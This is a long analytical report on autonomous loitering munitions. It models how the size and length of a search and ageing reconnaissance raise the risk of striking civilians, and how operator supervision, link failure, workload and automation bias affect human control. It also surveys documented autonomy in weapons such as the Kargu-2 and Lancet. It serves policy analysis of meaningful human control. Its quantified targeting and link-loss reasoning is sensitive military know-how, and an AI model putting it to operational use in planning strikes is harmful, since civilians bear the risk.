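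The commander has to decide on the chance of a wrong strike, and the gap between the lowest and highest estimates of that chance widens from 8 percentage points on the six-minute mission to 74 on the two-hour mission. The relative uncertainty in expected false matches shrinks, with the highest estimate about 75 times the lowest on the six-minute mission and 40 times the lowest on the two-hour mission. A commander prepared to accept a 10% risk of a wrong strike could approve the six-minute mission and would have to refuse the two-hour one, without knowing the true values in either case. On the half-hour mission, the estimates of that risk run from 1.5% to 59%, so the same commander should approve it at the lowest estimate and refuse it at the highest.

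A range of 0.1% to 2% for the error rate may be reasonable even for a weapon that has been through trials, because test results may not carry over to real use. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, shares this doubt. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the institute's report on the problem, calls the ways such weapons fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that tests cannot necessarily cover every problem a complex system might meet in complex surroundings.

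A commander can make some estimate of how often a munition will fail without being able to predict each failure, just as insurers can estimate roughly how many houses will burn down but not which ones. But insurers have records of fires in similar houses, and an army preparing to use a new munition in an unfamiliar valley has no such record. It is therefore sensible to assume a wide range for the error rate. This uncertainty impairs the commander's judgement most where the munition will encounter many vehicles.

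A commander can observe traffic more easily than an error rate, but only the vehicles already in the search area. About 5% of the vehicles that the munition encounters arrive after the search begins on the six-minute mission, compared with 20% on the half-hour mission and 50% on the two-hour mission. A good aerial picture taken just before the search could therefore show almost all the vehicles that the munition would encounter in six minutes, but only half of those it would encounter in two hours.

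### A tank column two hours later

Suppose scouts report four tanks and 20 civilian vehicles in 10 square kilometres of the wooded valley. Over the next hour, two tanks leave and 10 more civilian vehicles arrive. By the end of the second hour, all the tanks have gone and there are 40 civilian vehicles. As in the earlier example, the munition recognises 80% of tanks and mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for tanks. It sweeps the area once, encounters the vehicles in random order and attacks the first vehicle it identifies as a tank.

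| Age of the report when the munition searches | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Strikes a tank | Strikes a civilian vehicle | Finds no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 | 97% | 2.5% | under 1% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 30 | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 40 | 0% | 18% | 82% |

The number of civilian vehicles has doubled, but the chance of hitting one has risen about sevenfold. The extra traffic explains the smaller part of this increase. If all four tanks had stayed, the chance would be about 5%. It reaches 18% because the tanks have left. While tanks are present, the munition usually destroys one of them, and itself, before it reaches a lorry it would have mistaken for a tank. Once they have gone, it goes on to examine every vehicle in the valley.

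A commander may approve the mission based on the fresh report, which puts the risk at 2.5%, but the munition may search two hours later, when the risk is 18%. The estimate was correct for the valley the scouts saw, but by the time of the search it is wrong about both the tanks and the traffic. Both errors make the mission look safer than it is.

Article 36 (2016), in a background paper for the Geneva talks, notes that information about the surroundings becomes less accurate and relevant with time. People and objects may enter or leave unpredictably. The commander's own intent may also change after launch. For example, the commander may order two friendly tanks into the valley during the second hour. If the target profile does not distinguish one army's tanks from another's, the 0.5% error rate does not apply to them. The weapon recognises each tank with a probability of 80%, so the chance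 that it would match at least one of the two is 96%.

A munition still flying late in its loiter time has not yet found a match, which makes it less likely that the target is still in the area. Suppose that scouts reported a single tank, that the commander puts the chance that it is still there at 70%, and that the munition would miss a tank that is present 20% of the time. If the munition sweeps the area and finds nothing, either the tank has gone (30%) or the munition missed it (20% of 70%, or 14%). The chance that the tank is still there is now 14 out of 44, or about 32%.

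The length of the search affects how far anyone should trust the next match. With 20 civilian vehicles in the area, about 15% of matches on the first sweep would be wrong on average. On a second sweep, the share would rise to about 28% if each look is independent of the last, even though no new vehicle has entered the valley. An experienced soldier might grow more doubtful as the search went on, but software with a fixed threshold treats a match in the second hour the same as one in the first minute.

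### The argument from predictability

The literature on autonomous weapons usually treats these problems as matters of predictability. Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for UNIDIR, starts from the demand that a system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. Bode and Watts take from the study a distinction that fits the ageing report. Technical predictability is whether a system performs a task as accurately as it did in tests or earlier use. Operational predictability is whether people can anticipate its individual actions, which also depends on the surroundings, the enemy and how well the operator understands the system.

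In the example of the tank column, the weapon was technically predictable, with an error rate of 0.5% at every stage, but the commander still could not say whether it would hit a tank, a lorry or nothing. Spazian and colleagues conclude from UNIDIR's research that predictability is not a fixed quality that anyone can measure once and for all.

Bode and Watts argue that launching a loitering munition without knowing when and where it will strike loosens the link between what a person intended and what then happens. Their shorter article describes a growing distance in space and time between a person's deliberate judgement and the use of force. The anti-personnel models in their survey can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a radius of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, and one with a radius of 50 kilometres covers about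 7,900. A tenfold increase in range therefore makes a hundred times as much ground available for a search, although no single munition could search all of the larger circle and a commander may authorise a much smaller area.

Autonomous loitering munitions have been compared with explosive weapons that have wide-area effects, because an individual strike may fall anywhere within a large area. The comparison is only partly right, because a loitering munition explodes at one point, whereas a barrage damages much of the ground it falls on. But in both cases, the person planning the attack must consider everyone within the area, not just the people around one aim point.

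Article 36 holds that predictability depends on how a weapon interacts with its surroundings. It makes the strongest claim about area and time, concluding that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation necessarily reduce control. The calculations above support this where civilian traffic is present. However, adding area that the munition never scans may not change the number of false matches, although it makes the location of the strike less certain.

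The condition of "equal complexity" is important because, as Article 36 concedes, a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land. The same can hold for empty desert. If 100 square kilometres of desert contain one civilian vehicle at the start and another arrives during a two-hour search, the risk is only 1%, the same as for the six-minute mission in the countryside. But the commander must be confident that the desert is empty and will stay so, because if a convoy of 60 vehicles carrying displaced families drives in, the risk rises to about 27%. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* similarly argues that more complex surroundings and tasks create a greater need for direct human control.

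This also helps explain why older autonomous weapons caused less concern. *Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, discusses the Goalkeeper and Phalanx, gun systems that shoot down incoming missiles. These weapons stay in a fixed position, so their users can learn the surroundings and know roughly where the weapon will apply force. Mobile weapons, by contrast, can now operate over larger areas and for longer, which Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) attributes to smaller, lighter parts and longer battery life. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, but this observation is uncontroversial, and makers advertise their weapons' endurance.

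A commander never knows exactly what the enemy will do, but does choose the size of the search area and the length of the search, and so could reduce the uncertainty they add. Bode and Watts accept that war has always been unpredictable, citing Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, on friction and chance. Despite this uncertainty, Spazian and colleagues think limited autonomy could be feasible and lawful in specific tasks and conditions. They think it unlikely that a system that carried out every step of a mission by itself would be technically feasible, militarily desirable or lawful.

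*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a UNIDIR collection of scenarios for lethal autonomous weapon systems, notes that the ICRC wants limits on duration, geographical scope and scale. Limiting each search reduces the overall risk less if the army then conducts more searches. Suppose a commander replaces the two-hour search of 100 square kilometres with ten half-hour searches of 10 square kilometres each. Together, they encounter 250 civilian vehicles, and the chance of at least one false match is still 71%.

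Smaller missions help mainly because the commander can make a new decision before each one. Article 36 argues that people can assess the risk to civilians more accurately if they consider specific events in a narrower area and over a shorter period. With ten missions, the commander can check a current picture before each one, cancel the search around the market town, and end the operation once it is clear that the tanks have left. A commander who approves all ten in the morning, using a single old report, loses most of this benefit.

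### When loitering improves the judgement

A long flight can also improve a commander's judgement. Dan Gettinger and Holland Michel, whose study of loitering munitions Bode and Watts describe as arguably the most influential, see the ability to stay above the battlefield as giving soldiers extra time to "decide when and what to strike". They add that it may help soldiers tell combatants from civilians better than they could with mortars, rockets or small missiles. A mortar crew has to judge the situation before firing and cannot delay the shell if a bus then approaches the target. A person watching video from a munition circling overhead can delay the strike until the bus has passed, or call it off because the tank's crew has climbed out to surrender.

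Holland Michel has written about both the unpredictability of autonomous systems and the extra time that loitering gives soldiers. The two views are compatible because they concern different uses of that time. If an operator approves the target at the end of a two-hour flight, the last human judgement is seconds old when the munition strikes, but it may be two hours old if the munition selects its own target. Article 36's claim about longer duration applies to independent operation, so a flight that a person watches throughout does not contradict it.

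The extra time improves the judgement only if someone receives new information during the flight, can understand it and act on it, and is free to end the mission without a strike. Near the end of the loiter time, an operator who cannot recover the munition may be tempted to accept a doubtful match, because the army will otherwise lose the weapon without striking a target. Search area still matters under supervision. An operator who caught nine out of ten false matches would reduce the risk of the two-hour mission from 86% to 18%, which is still higher than the 12% risk of the unsupervised half-hour mission.

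The software could also use the time to take a second look before the weapon attacks, but how much this reduces the risk depends on whether its errors are independent. If the weapon wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 200, and its errors on the two looks are independent, it will wrongly match the same vehicle twice only once in 40,000 cases. Requiring two matches would then cut the risk of wrongly matching at least one of 400 civilian vehicles from 86% to 1%, though the weapon would also miss more tanks. But if a certain lorry resembles a tank from every side, the software will repeat its mistake on the second look, and the risk from such lorries will not fall. Real errors probably lie between these extremes.

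It may be fairest to compare an unsupervised munition with whatever the army would otherwise use. A commander with a two-hour-old report and no working radio link might otherwise order artillery to fire at the tanks' last known position. The shells would land there whether or not the tanks had moved. In the example of the tank column, the munition finds no match in 82% of such cases and attacks nothing. If families have since stopped at that position, the munition may well be less dangerous than artillery. If the position is now an empty field and civilian traffic is elsewhere in the valley, the munition puts that traffic at risk, whereas artillery would only waste shells. A commander can judge the ground around one aim point from a map much more easily than a whole valley. The commander could also send a reconnaissance drone first, although the tanks may get further away in the meantime.

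## What an operator can supervise after launch

An operator who follows the search may be able to stop some of the false matches that a commander could not foresee at launch. Approval and veto apply to a single strike, while recall ends the whole mission, whether or not the munition has found anything. An operator might recall a munition because friendly tanks are about to enter the valley, for example. The law of war can also require someone to cancel an attack, which is possible after launch only if the munition can still receive commands.

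| | What has to get through | If nothing gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A picture to the operator, then permission to the munition | No strike |
| Veto | A picture to the operator, then a refusal to the munition before time runs out | The strike goes ahead, unless the munition is programmed to break off |
| Recall | An order to the munition before it hits something | The mission goes on, with the same exception |

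### What the operator needs

Watching the video feed, approving a strike and recalling the munition all depend on a radio link. Video needs far more capacity than a short command, so a weak link may still carry a recall after the picture has frozen. The operator can then end the mission but has no basis for approving a strike.

The operator's video has to show more than the target. Bode and Watts report that loitering munitions usually carry one camera for colour or greyscale video and another for infrared. By day, colour video may show the red cross on an ambulance or a crew with raised hands, details that a thermal profile for armoured vehicles leaves out. At night, the operator may have only the thermal image that the software has just matched to that profile. The view also has to include the target's surroundings, because a close-up of a turret can confirm that a vehicle is a tank without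 showing a bus parked behind it.

The operator then needs time to take in the picture. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous strike, with exceptions for urgent defence. ARI based the figure on research that includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. In less than about three seconds, people cannot form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Five seconds is, as ARI says, a bare minimum. A person might notice a bus in that time but could hardly find out whether the passengers are soldiers.

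The operator also has little time to intervene during the attack itself. At 185 kilometres an hour, the Harpy's top speed, a munition covers the last kilometre in about 19 seconds. If the operator needs seven seconds to understand a change on the ground, such as a child running up to the tank, and the command takes one more to arrive, the operator can stop the attack only if the change happens while the munition is at least about 400 metres away.

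Someone has to tell the operator during the flight about relevant facts the camera does not show, for example that the building behind the tank is a clinic or that a ceasefire began at noon.

Operators must also know what their own commands do. ARI describes two accidents with the Patriot air-defence missile during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later, a tactical director ordered units to bring their launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the order caused the system to engage another friendly aircraft automatically. The director either did not know the order would do this or forgot under pressure.

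Finally, the operator must be free to refuse an attack. If refusals require an explanation and approvals don't, a tired operator has a reason to approve. An operator also has a reason to approve if a superior has already declared every armoured vehicle in the area hostile.

### When the link fails

Before launch, the army has to decide whether the munition will continue, return or disable itself if the link breaks.

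A munition that needs approval to attack can safely keep searching until the link comes back. If it is allowed to switch to autonomous engagement, the commander has authorised an unsupervised search that begins whenever the link fails. Jamming in Ukraine has increased the pressure to allow this. ARI calls the loss of communications both the strongest operational case for autonomy and the situation in which unintended attacks are most likely.

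A munition that loses its link can return only if it is able to land and has enough fuel and working navigation. Bode and Watts note that satellite navigation can also be jammed, so the munition might not find its way back. It would also be carrying a live warhead towards its own side. A munition that disables itself avoids that flight, but the army loses the weapon and something may still fall on people below. If munitions return or disable themselves whenever they lose the link, an enemy who can jam it could defeat them all without shooting at them, which gives armies a reason to prefer munitions that continue without it.

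What the munition does when the link fails can matter as much as the operator's skill. In the earlier two-hour mission, with no tanks left in the area, the risk of a wrong strike was 86% without an operator and 18% with one who caught nine out of ten false matches. Suppose the link fails before the search begins on three missions out of ten. The overall risk is then about 38% if the munition continues on its own (0.3 × 86% + 0.7 × 18%) and about 13% if it gives up the mission (0.7 × 18%).

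Short interruptions to the link also weaken a veto. If the operator has 20 seconds to object and the link is down for 15 of them, the lack of an objection does not mean the operator has agreed. A veto is therefore worth little unless the countdown stops while the link is down.

### One operator and twenty munitions

Armies want one person to supervise several munitions. Bode and Watts report that WB Group, the Polish maker of the Warmate, claims a single operator can control up to ten munitions at once in a coordinated attack.

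In the earlier search area with 4 tanks and 400 civilian vehicles, one munition produced an average of 5.2 matches, 3.2 of them tanks and 2 of them civilian vehicles. If 20 munitions searched 20 such areas for two hours and the operator had to judge every match, there would be an average of 20 × 5.2 = 104 matches in 7,200 seconds, or one about every 69 seconds. With ten munitions, the interval would be about 138 seconds.

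Matches arrive less often as the operator approves strikes, because each munition strikes only once. An operator who made no mistakes and approved the first real tank each munition found would judge about 30 matches in all. But while all 20 munitions are still searching, matches arrive at a rate of one every 69 seconds.

Matches arrive every 69 seconds on average, but not at regular intervals. If they come at random, about 35% follow the previous match within 30 seconds. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each match is busy 43% of the time, and a new match waits about 11 seconds on average. A full minute is not long for checking a map and asking headquarters a question, but spending that long on each match raises the busy time to 87% and the average wait to nearly three minutes, during which a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about two kilometres.

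If the operator must approve each attack, a queue of matches wastes time, and the munition may lose sight of the vehicle. If the munition will attack unless the operator vetoes it, a queue is dangerous because the time to refuse one match can run out while the operator is still looking at the previous one. Each new match also comes from a different area, with its own farms, roads and friendly troops. Bode and Watts argue that automation can give operators less to do but make their task more complex, because they have to understand what the system is likely to do and what its limits are.

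Fewer false matches would reduce this workload, but they may also make the operator less careful. In the earlier example with 4 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles, an operator would see on average 160 tanks for every civilian vehicle. An operator who approved everything would be right more than 99% of the time and would almost never encounter an error. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more errors from over-relying on an automated aid when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

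### Do people accept the machine's suggestion?

Experiments have found that people sometimes rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which psychologists call automation bias. They have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Colin Holbrook's team at the University of California, Merced, ran two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants, according to the Houston Herald. The researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage after a drone strike, then urged them to treat the exercise as real. Participants chose whether to strike, heard a robot's unreliable advice and could then change their minds. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* reports that their first choices were right about 70% of the time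 and their final ones about 50%. Interviews suggested that participants took the task seriously, so carelessness alone does not explain the result.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,016 adults in nine countries, about 1,000 in each. After five practice rounds, each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

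When an algorithm gave the advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20% predicted chance of switching their answer. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much. The figures support this only indirectly, because they count all changed answers, including switches to correct advice. People switched most often when the adviser was a thoroughly tested human, so deference was not limited to machines.

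Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, came closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the aircraft's visible features. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the survey group. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the estimated rates are about 8% and 18%, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

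The cadets also took testing into account, switching in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The public barely distinguished between the two. Military training may explain the difference, but the comparison cannot prove it because the cadets also came from one selective institution, did better in the practice rounds and took the test three years after the public did. They were no better than the public at accepting correct advice.

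*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when expected civilian harm was high. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, but that more detailed information removed the gap. He found no sign of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

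These results may differ from those of the drone simulation because of who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four studies without bias, experts worked on tasks that suited their expertise. Where studies found bias among experts doing their usual kind of work, it was much weaker. Five of the studies with bias had recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, where workers gain by finishing fast. The examples are civilian, and thirteen studies are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern fits the results for the cadets and the Israeli personnel.

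### How close the experiments come to a strike

The aircraft test resembles supervising a munition in that people must judge partly hidden objects under time pressure, with advice of uncertain quality. But participants gave their own answer before they heard the advice, so the test measured how easily they changed their minds. A munition's operator usually sees a vehicle because the software has already matched it, and may never form an independent opinion. The test could therefore underestimate how often operators would follow the software in a strike.

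The aircraft question also had a correct answer, which participants could identify from the wings and tail. An operator who correctly recognises a tank may still have to work out whether its crew is surrendering. Kahn and colleagues add that they could test only whether people wrongly acted on bad advice, not whether they failed to act when a system gave no warning. An operator with a veto can make the second kind of error by doing nothing.

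The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, so it cannot show how they would judge the hundredth match after two hours, when friendly troops are asking for help and each refusal might let a real tank through. None of these experiments provides an error rate that an army could apply to a munition's operator. They do show that over-reliance happens often enough to matter, though it is not inevitable.

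### When control becomes nominal

Bode and Watts claim that targeting by sensors on mobile, long-range munitions could make human control over particular strikes "more nominal than meaningful". An operator would still press a button, but the decision would in practice have been made already. They point to uncertainty about where and when a strike will happen, operator overload, and the short time operators may have to review a target. They reached a similar conclusion in their earlier research on air-defence systems. ARI goes further and argues that supervision becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions.

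The word "potentially" matters because Bode and Watts worked from public information about 24 munitions and three wars, which they acknowledge cannot show exactly how much control operators exercise. They did not count how often operators refused a match or how often those refusals were correct. The Patriot accidents support ARI's warning about speed, since the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds to decide. But the operator of a munition that circles for an hour can often delay a decision, unlike a Patriot crew expecting an incoming missile.

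Operators can also cause deaths by overriding a system that is correct. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

The experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel are evidence against the claim that military operators will simply approve whatever appears on the screen. They also suggest that operators do better with training on the system and information they can use to check its suggestions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best interfaces make users verify the machine's output themselves, while simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust.

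Even good operators may be unable to correct a bad order. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed suspected fighters in Gaza as targets, said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, more sceptical operators might have changed little.

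An army could test whether its operators have control in practice or only in name. During exercises, it could mix recordings of buses, wrecks and ambulances into the target matches that operators are asked to approve, and count how many they reject at different speeds and hours of the day. If they approve nearly all of these false targets, the approval step does little to prevent mistaken strikes.

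### What a poor picture does to approval

The 104 matches from the 20 munitions included 64 of tanks and 40 of civilian vehicles, so 38% were wrong. Suppose that an operator with a clear picture approves 95% of the tanks and 10% of the civilian vehicles. That gives about 61 correct approvals and 4 wrong ones, and only 6% of the approved matches are wrong. If a blurred picture leads the same operator to approve 90% of the tanks and 80% of the civilian vehicles, about 58 approvals are correct and 32 are wrong. The wrong share is then 36%, almost as high as without an operator. (Twenty munitions could not carry out all these strikes, but the shares show how far anyone could trust an approval.)

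A more cautious operator might refuse most matches on a blurred picture, approving, say, 30% of the tanks and 25% of the civilian vehicles. Wrong approvals would then fall from 32 to 10, but they would still make up 34% of all approvals. Caution would reduce harm here mainly by reducing the number of strikes, much as launching fewer munitions would.

Poor pictures may also make people rely more on the machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who received advice from an algorithm switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft. The effect is small, but it would weaken supervision when the operator can already contribute least. If the operator and the software have only the same thermal image, both may well mistake the same lorry for a tank. A colour camera, a second viewing angle or a report from a scout would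 give the operator an independent reason to disagree.

### Control before launch

An operator's ability to supervise depends on conditions that the commander sets at the start, so it is risky to authorise a larger area or a longer flight on the grounds that an operator will be watching. If traffic is evenly spread and the munitions can cover the ground, doubling each search area doubles the number of matches. The operator of the 20 munitions would then have about 35 seconds for each match instead of 69. The staff also have to find out before the flight where the clinics and friendly patrols are, because an operator with seconds to decide cannot start looking for them.

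The commander's and operator's checks can also weaken each other if each person relies on care that the other hasn't taken. The commander may accept a doubtful report because the operator will look at the target, and the operator may then accept a doubtful picture because the commander has cleared the area.

How much a commander can leave to the operator depends on whether the munition can strike without the operator. If it can strike after the link fails, the search area and loiter time should be acceptable even without supervision, because the link may fail during the flight. If it cannot strike without approval, a wider search may be reasonable, provided the operator has a clear picture and enough time to use it. Even then, someone has to decide before launch how many munitions that operator will supervise.

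## How much autonomy is documented in weapons now in use

Whether a munition can strike without its operator depends on its software and on how the army has configured it, and armies publish little about either. Outsiders can look for four kinds of evidence. A maker's statement shows what the company wants buyers to believe. An official document commits a government or a United Nations body to a claim, though the government may be at war with the weapon's owner. Wreckage shows what the weapon carried. The strongest evidence would be confirmation, by someone with no stake in the answer, that the weapon and not a person picked the target in a particular strike. None of the cases below meets that standard.

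### The 2023 catalogue

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) compiles what companies, defence ministries, the press and social media accounts had published about 24 loitering munitions by early 2023. Three of the weapons attack radars, eight attack armour and 13 attack people. The categories overlap, since the Israeli company UVision also sells its anti-armour Hero-120 for use against people.

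In the study that accompanies the catalogue, Bode and Watts say they preferred material from makers and ministries to press reports. This guards against journalists' mistakes but makes the study depend on sellers' claims. They found that all 24 munitions seem able to do at least some of their own navigation. Makers or reporters say at least eight have software that recognises targets or objects. These eight include two anti-armour weapons, the American Switchblade 600 and the South Korean Devil Killer, though the Devil Killer apparently never found a buyer and so is not in use.

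Most makers say that an operator approves each strike, but Bode and Watts conclude that the munitions they examined appear to have a "latent capability" to identify, select and strike targets without further human intervention. Their count does not fully support this conclusion, because recognition software is documented for a third of the sample, and a munition that can recognise a tank still needs software that lets it attack without an operator's approval.

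Watts and Bode acknowledge that they neither used the weapons in their catalogue nor watched any tests, and they call their entries indicative. They also could not find out under what rules armies operate the munitions, so a function described in a brochure may never have been used in combat. The catalogue covers only 24 weapons, while Dan Gettinger has compiled a list of more than 200 one-way attack drones, not all of them in service, according to Drone Wars' *Small drones, big problem*. In 2023 Watts and Bode found references to artificial intelligence in only two of the 24, but simple forms of it have since become standard on some of the cheapest drones in Ukraine.

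### Three functions behind one word

A company that calls its munition autonomous may mean any of three functions.

With lock-on, an operator chooses an object on the screen and the software steers the munition into it. With target suggestion, the software points out possible targets and the operator decides whether to attack. Search and strike is an autonomous engagement, in which no person chooses the object.

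Advertising obscures these differences. Elbit Systems, another Israeli company, calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says that it strikes "operator-designated targets". WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" in which its Warmate follows selected targets on video. Both descriptions sound like lock-on, but Elbit also claims that the SkyStriker can locate its targets, so it may do more than that. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the CNAS working paper on autonomy, has observed that what such advertising calls autonomy often consists of correcting the weapon's flight towards a target that a person has identified.

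The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, reportedly attacks radars by itself when it uses its radio seeker, but needs an operator's guidance when it uses its cameras against targets that emit no signal. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is thus willing to sell a weapon that attacks radars autonomously, but keeps a person involved when the target is harder to recognise, such as a parked vehicle.

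Of the three, target suggestion is the hardest to tell from search and strike by looking at the hardware. Both need a camera, a processor and recognition software, and the difference may be a single setting. The two can also be similar in use. In Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), a Ukrainian user praises software that spots a target a kilometre away and draws a square around it even if the operator can't see it. An operator who approves a strike on that square before seeing what is in it is relying on the software alone to identify the object.

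### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of autonomous search and strike concerns the Turkish Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter that can fly for 30 minutes. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on the civil war in Libya, including fighting a year earlier between forces allied to the Government of National Accord and those of General Khalifa Haftar. In one paragraph of its 500-plus-page report, the panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition. News media presented this as the first time a loitering munition had autonomously targeted soldiers.

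The panel claimed less than that, since its word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely flown aircraft hit any particular convoy. Bode and Watts point out that the panel mentioned significant casualties in the battle but did not state outright that the Kargu-2 had hurt anyone or had been flying in an autonomous mode.

A drone that attacks without a data link does not necessarily search for its target. In 2018 the maker, STM, advertised that an operator could enter a target's coordinates and leave the rest to the drone. Used this way, the drone needs no link, but a person has chosen the place. The panel's summary, "fire, forget and find", does suggest a search, but the claim rests mostly on the word "find".

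STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button, and a spokesperson called the panel's information speculative and unverified. But the company had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and its 2018 video appears to show the drone identifying a stationary pick-up truck, which it then strikes. After the panel's report, STM described only the navigation as autonomous. Bode and Watts think the company changed its wording but left the drone much as it was. The timing of the change supports their view and makes STM's denial hard to rely on. It does not prove the panel right, because a drone that can attack by itself may still have been under an operator's control that day.

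In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee in April 2023, Watts presented the episode as a claim that the maker disputes, and as a reason to examine how armies use the loitering munitions they already have. The evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion.

### Five weapons used or sold against vehicles

The fullest account of the Russian weapons is CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. It draws on more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, but no classified information. Much of its technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has access to the wreckage but also has a reason to stress the danger.

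| Weapon | Sensors | Published endurance or range | Stated human role | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop (Israel) | Daylight and infrared cameras | 9 hours | Operator selects the target on video and can abort | Maker's statement; reports of use do not settle who chose the targets |
| Hero-120 (Israel) | Daylight and infrared cameras | 60 minutes | Operator controls the attack and can abort | Maker's statement |
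| Lancet-3 (Russia) | Camera | 40 minutes | People select the target, though the maker claims it can find one alone | Maker's statements, which go further than the operator's account and expert analysis |
| Molniya (Russia) | Camera | 30 to 80 km, depending on version | Operator locks on to the target | Open sources and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers |
| V2U (Russia) | Cameras and laser altimeter | 40 to 60 km for the battery version | None possible after launch in versions without a modem | Official Ukrainian claims and examination of wreckage |

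Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops when it went to war with Armenia in 2020. IAI says that the Harop's operator picks the target on video. One analyst says instead that Azerbaijan flew old biplanes without pilots towards Armenian air defences, and that when the radars began to track them, Harops followed the radar signals down. If he is right, those strikes could have happened without anyone looking at video of the target. Watts and Bode list only cameras among the Harop's sensors, which is evidence against his account. Videos of the explosions cannot settle the question, because they show what the weapon hit but not what its operator did. Bode and Watts leave open whether the Harop has an autonomous mode that its users do not use.

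The Harop's record against vehicles is even less clear. Open-source lists of Armenian losses to loitering munitions include tanks and trucks, but do not identify which munition destroyed each one. During earlier fighting in 2016, an Armenian spokesman said a Harop had struck a bus carrying military volunteers, killing seven. If the weapon worked as IAI describes, an operator selected the bus on a screen.

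The two best-known weapons in American service or production raise fewer doubts about their current autonomy than about their future autonomy. The US Marine Corps selected the Hero-120 in June 2021. Its maker, UVision, says that the operator can break off an attack and return the munition to loitering. The munition's catalogue entry lists only one autonomous attack function, tracking a moving target. The Switchblade's maker, AeroVironment, similarly advertises that the munition will follow a target once an operator marks it.

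AeroVironment says that operators of the smaller Switchblade 300 must approve each strike. Its officials have also claimed that the technology for a "fully autonomous mission with Switchblade pretty much exists today". Both statements can be true if approval is a rule the company and its customers have chosen to keep. But an army could drop such a rule without buying a new weapon, and outside observers might not notice.

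Outside evidence suggests that the Lancet is less autonomous than its maker, ZALA Aero, claims. The company advertises that the weapon can locate and strike a given target autonomously. In 2022 the head of Rostec, the state group that owns ZALA Aero, said that the Lancet could carry out reconnaissance and attack by itself. CSIS, however, describes a procedure in which a separate drone films possible targets, a ground station selects one, and the Lancet receives the target's coordinates and picture.

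A Lancet operator said in an interview that during the final approach he can switch on an aid called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". CSIS links the name to IRRA, software that ZALA's civilian drones use to spot fires and damaged power equipment. So the operator seems to have been describing a form of lock-on. Ukrainian specialists doubted that even lock-on was used in one attack on a naval drone, because the manoeuvres in the video looked to them as if a person was flying the Lancet.

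### Why jamming favours lock-on

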